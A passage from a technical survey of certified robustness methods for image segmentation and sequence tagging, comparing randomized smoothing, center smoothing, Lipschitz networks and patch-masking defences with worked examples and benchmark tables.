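The two-pixel example shows how much locality this requires. Let b₁ and b₂ be the squared lengths of the perturbation in the left and right halves, so b₁ + b₂ ≤ 1. Suppose that each label also depends on the other half, with a weight of 0.25. The left certificate fails once b₁ + 0.25b₂ reaches 0.64, and the right one fails once 0.25b₁ + b₂ does. Adding the two conditions shows that both can fail only if b₁ + b₂ ≥ 1.28/1.25 = 1.024, which is slightly over the budget, so at least one label is still safe. At a weight of 0.3, the attacker needs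 only about 0.985, which is within the budget, so the guarantee no longer holds.

On Pascal VOC images at half size, SegCertify with σ = 0.1 had an mIoU of 46.3% and an average certified radius of 0.24. Localised smoothing reached about 52.4% and 0.25, but it needed separate noisy copies for each of 15 grid cells, or 153,600 per image. With as many copies, SegCertify was better over most of the mIoU range, and localised smoothing was better only at some of the higher values. More recent work reports that localised smoothing takes 1,204 seconds per image on Cityscapes.

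### Bounding how far the whole output moves

Center smoothing, the method of Kumar and Goldstein, requires a distance between outputs that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, such as 1 − IoU between two object masks. The outputs do not have to consist of separate labels. The method runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

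Let R be a radius around the clean output that still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any perturbation of length ε. The smallest ball for the attacked image also contains at least half of them, so the two balls share at least one output. The attacked ball cannot be larger than R, because it is the smallest that suffices. Going from one centre to the other through the shared output gives

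d(clean output, attacked output) ≤ 2R

Finding the smallest ball is too slow in practice, so the method returns the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound to 3R. R is the distance from the returned output that contains a share Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs, plus a margin for sampling error. For σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.17, that share is 75%. If 75% of the noisy masks lie within a distance of 0.1 of the returned mask, no attack of this size can push the IoU between the clean and attacked masks below 0.7. Once R reaches 1/3, the bound no longer rules out any mask.

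The bound limits how much an output can change and does not measure accuracy, so a wrong mask that does not change satisfies it. Schuchardt and colleagues found center smoothing worse than both SegCertify and their own method for counting stable pixels on Pascal VOC. Center smoothing's main advantage is on outputs without a fixed set of parts. For example, the number of word edits between two transcripts is a valid distance, so the method could in principle certify a speech recogniser.

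### Certificates without sampling

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* replaces the noisy copies with a network built to limit how much its output can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The paper constrains the layers of a DeepLabV3-like network to give it this property. The network has no attention layers, because standard attention has no such limit.

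To change a label, an attacker has to close the margin m between the top two class scores. The cheapest way lowers one by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, a move of length m/√2. A correctly labelled pixel is therefore safe up to

Rᵢ = mᵢ / (√2 · L)

All pixels share one limit on how far the complete output can move, so their squared radii add up. Suppose three pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09, and the limit is 0.1. Each could change alone. Changing the two with the smallest radii requires 0.0036 + 0.0049 = 0.0085, which is within the squared limit of 0.01, but adding the third would bring the total to 0.0166, so at most two can change. This collective certificate does not require locality, and computing it only requires sorting the pixels by radius.

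*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* compares the method with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Passes through the network | Seconds per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 62.1 | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63.3 | 84.8% |

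The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster. The comparison at 0.1 slightly favors the Lipschitz network's accuracy, because every certificate at 0.17 also holds at 0.1. SegCertify with 120 passes would therefore certify at least 84.8% at 0.1, in nearly the same time as with 80. According to the paper, Lipschitz networks do not easily match smoothing that uses many samples or diffusion models, as in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023).

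Another alternative, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), uses conformal inference, a statistical method that estimates the range of likely outputs from a sample. Probabilistic guarantees of this kind usually concern inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, whereas an attacker picks the worst input. A tester should check the distribution before treating such a guarantee as protection against attack.

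### Masking out a patch

A patch can change pixel values by any amount, so a limit on the change's ℓ2 length is of little use against it. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the patch's size and allows any content and position. Its method, Demasked Smoothing, hides parts of the image, fills the gaps with an inpainting network and segments the results with any existing model.

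For certified recovery, the method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes at least five masked versions, each showing a different set of columns. The patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two versions. With five versions, a pixel that gets the same label in all of them still gets that label in at least three after an attack, so the majority label cannot change. The drawback is that each version shows only about a fifth of the real image.

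Certified detection hides much less of the image. It moves a single masking strip across the image so that at least one position covers the whole patch, wherever it is. A pixel passes if its label in the ordinary prediction matches its label in every masked version. If a pixel passes both before and after an attack, its label must be the same, because the masked version that hides the patch is the same in both cases. An attacker therefore can't change the label of a pixel that passed on the clean image without setting off an alarm.

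On ADE20K, detection certified 63% of pixels against a patch covering 1% of the image, and recovery certified 46% against a patch covering 0.5%. Detection leaves the clean segmentation unchanged but raises an alarm at every pixel that fails the comparison, so if 63% pass on clean images, about 37% raise false alarms. Certifying the 2,000 validation images on five GPUs took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection.

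### Extending certificates to taggers

Short outputs avoid part of the problem with segmentation maps because the whole output is more likely to stay the same under noise. If each tag in a 20-word sentence stays the same in 99% of noisy copies, independently of the others, the complete tagging stays the same in 82% of them. Smoothing can then treat the complete tagging as a single class and certify it under the exact-match standard.

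Adding Gaussian noise to word vectors certifies a tagger's output only against small shifts of those vectors. An attacker replaces whole words, and a new word's vector may lie far outside the certified radius. Certifying the tagger against this attack requires noise that replaces words at random and a guarantee stated in terms of the number of words replaced.

Schuchardt and colleagues say that collective certificates suit tagging and named entity recognition, among other tasks, because a word's tag depends on nearby words. But their experiments cover only graphs, and an encoder that reads the whole sentence breaks strict locality. A CRF layer can also break it by passing a change along the sequence.

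### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What the attacker cannot change | Allowed perturbation | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | Any label on which the model did not abstain | ℓ2 length | Stated probability |
| Adaptive hierarchies | Any certified label, exact or coarse | ℓ2 length | Stated probability |
| Collective certificate for graphs | More than a certain number of labels | Number of changed attributes and links | Same as the single-node certificates |
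| Localised smoothing | More than a certain number of labels | ℓ2 length in the segmentation tests | Stated probability |
| Center smoothing | The output by more than a certain distance | ℓ2 length | Stated probability |
| Lipschitz network | More than a certain number of correct labels | ℓ2 length | Certain |
| Demasked Smoothing | A certified label, or in detection the label without an alarm | One patch of limited size | Certain |

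The stated probability applies to each image. At 99.9%, a run over 100,000 images could include about 100 with a false certificate.

### The gap between certificates and attacks

Most attacks on segmentation limit the change to each colour value, and ℓ2 certificates cover only very small changes of this kind. A full-size Cityscapes image has 6.3 million colour values. On a scale of 0 to 1, changing all of them by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 9.8, which is 58 times the radius of 0.17. That radius covers a change of 1/255 in only about 1,850 values. Even SegCertify's largest radius, 0.82, does not cover a change of 0.1/255 in every value. ALMAProx ruined ordinary Cityscapes maps with a median change of 0.24/255, so a model can have valid certificates for most of its pixels and still fail under such an attack.

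A fair comparison of certified accuracy and accuracy under attack uses the same model and norm for both. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* attacked its Lipschitz network on 500 photographs of pets with PDPGD and two other attacks, keeping the worst result for each image. Accuracy under attack stayed above the certified accuracy, as it must, and the gap widened as the perturbation budget grew. Part of the gap comes from the proof, which counts output changes that no real input could produce. The attacks may also have missed worse perturbations.

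A certificate can also be valid but too weak to be useful. The same paper certified a network that outlines polyps (growths in the bowel) in endoscope images. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss at most 61% of polyp pixels, and at 0.3, at most 87%. An attack on that network would show whether it can actually be made to miss nearly that many.
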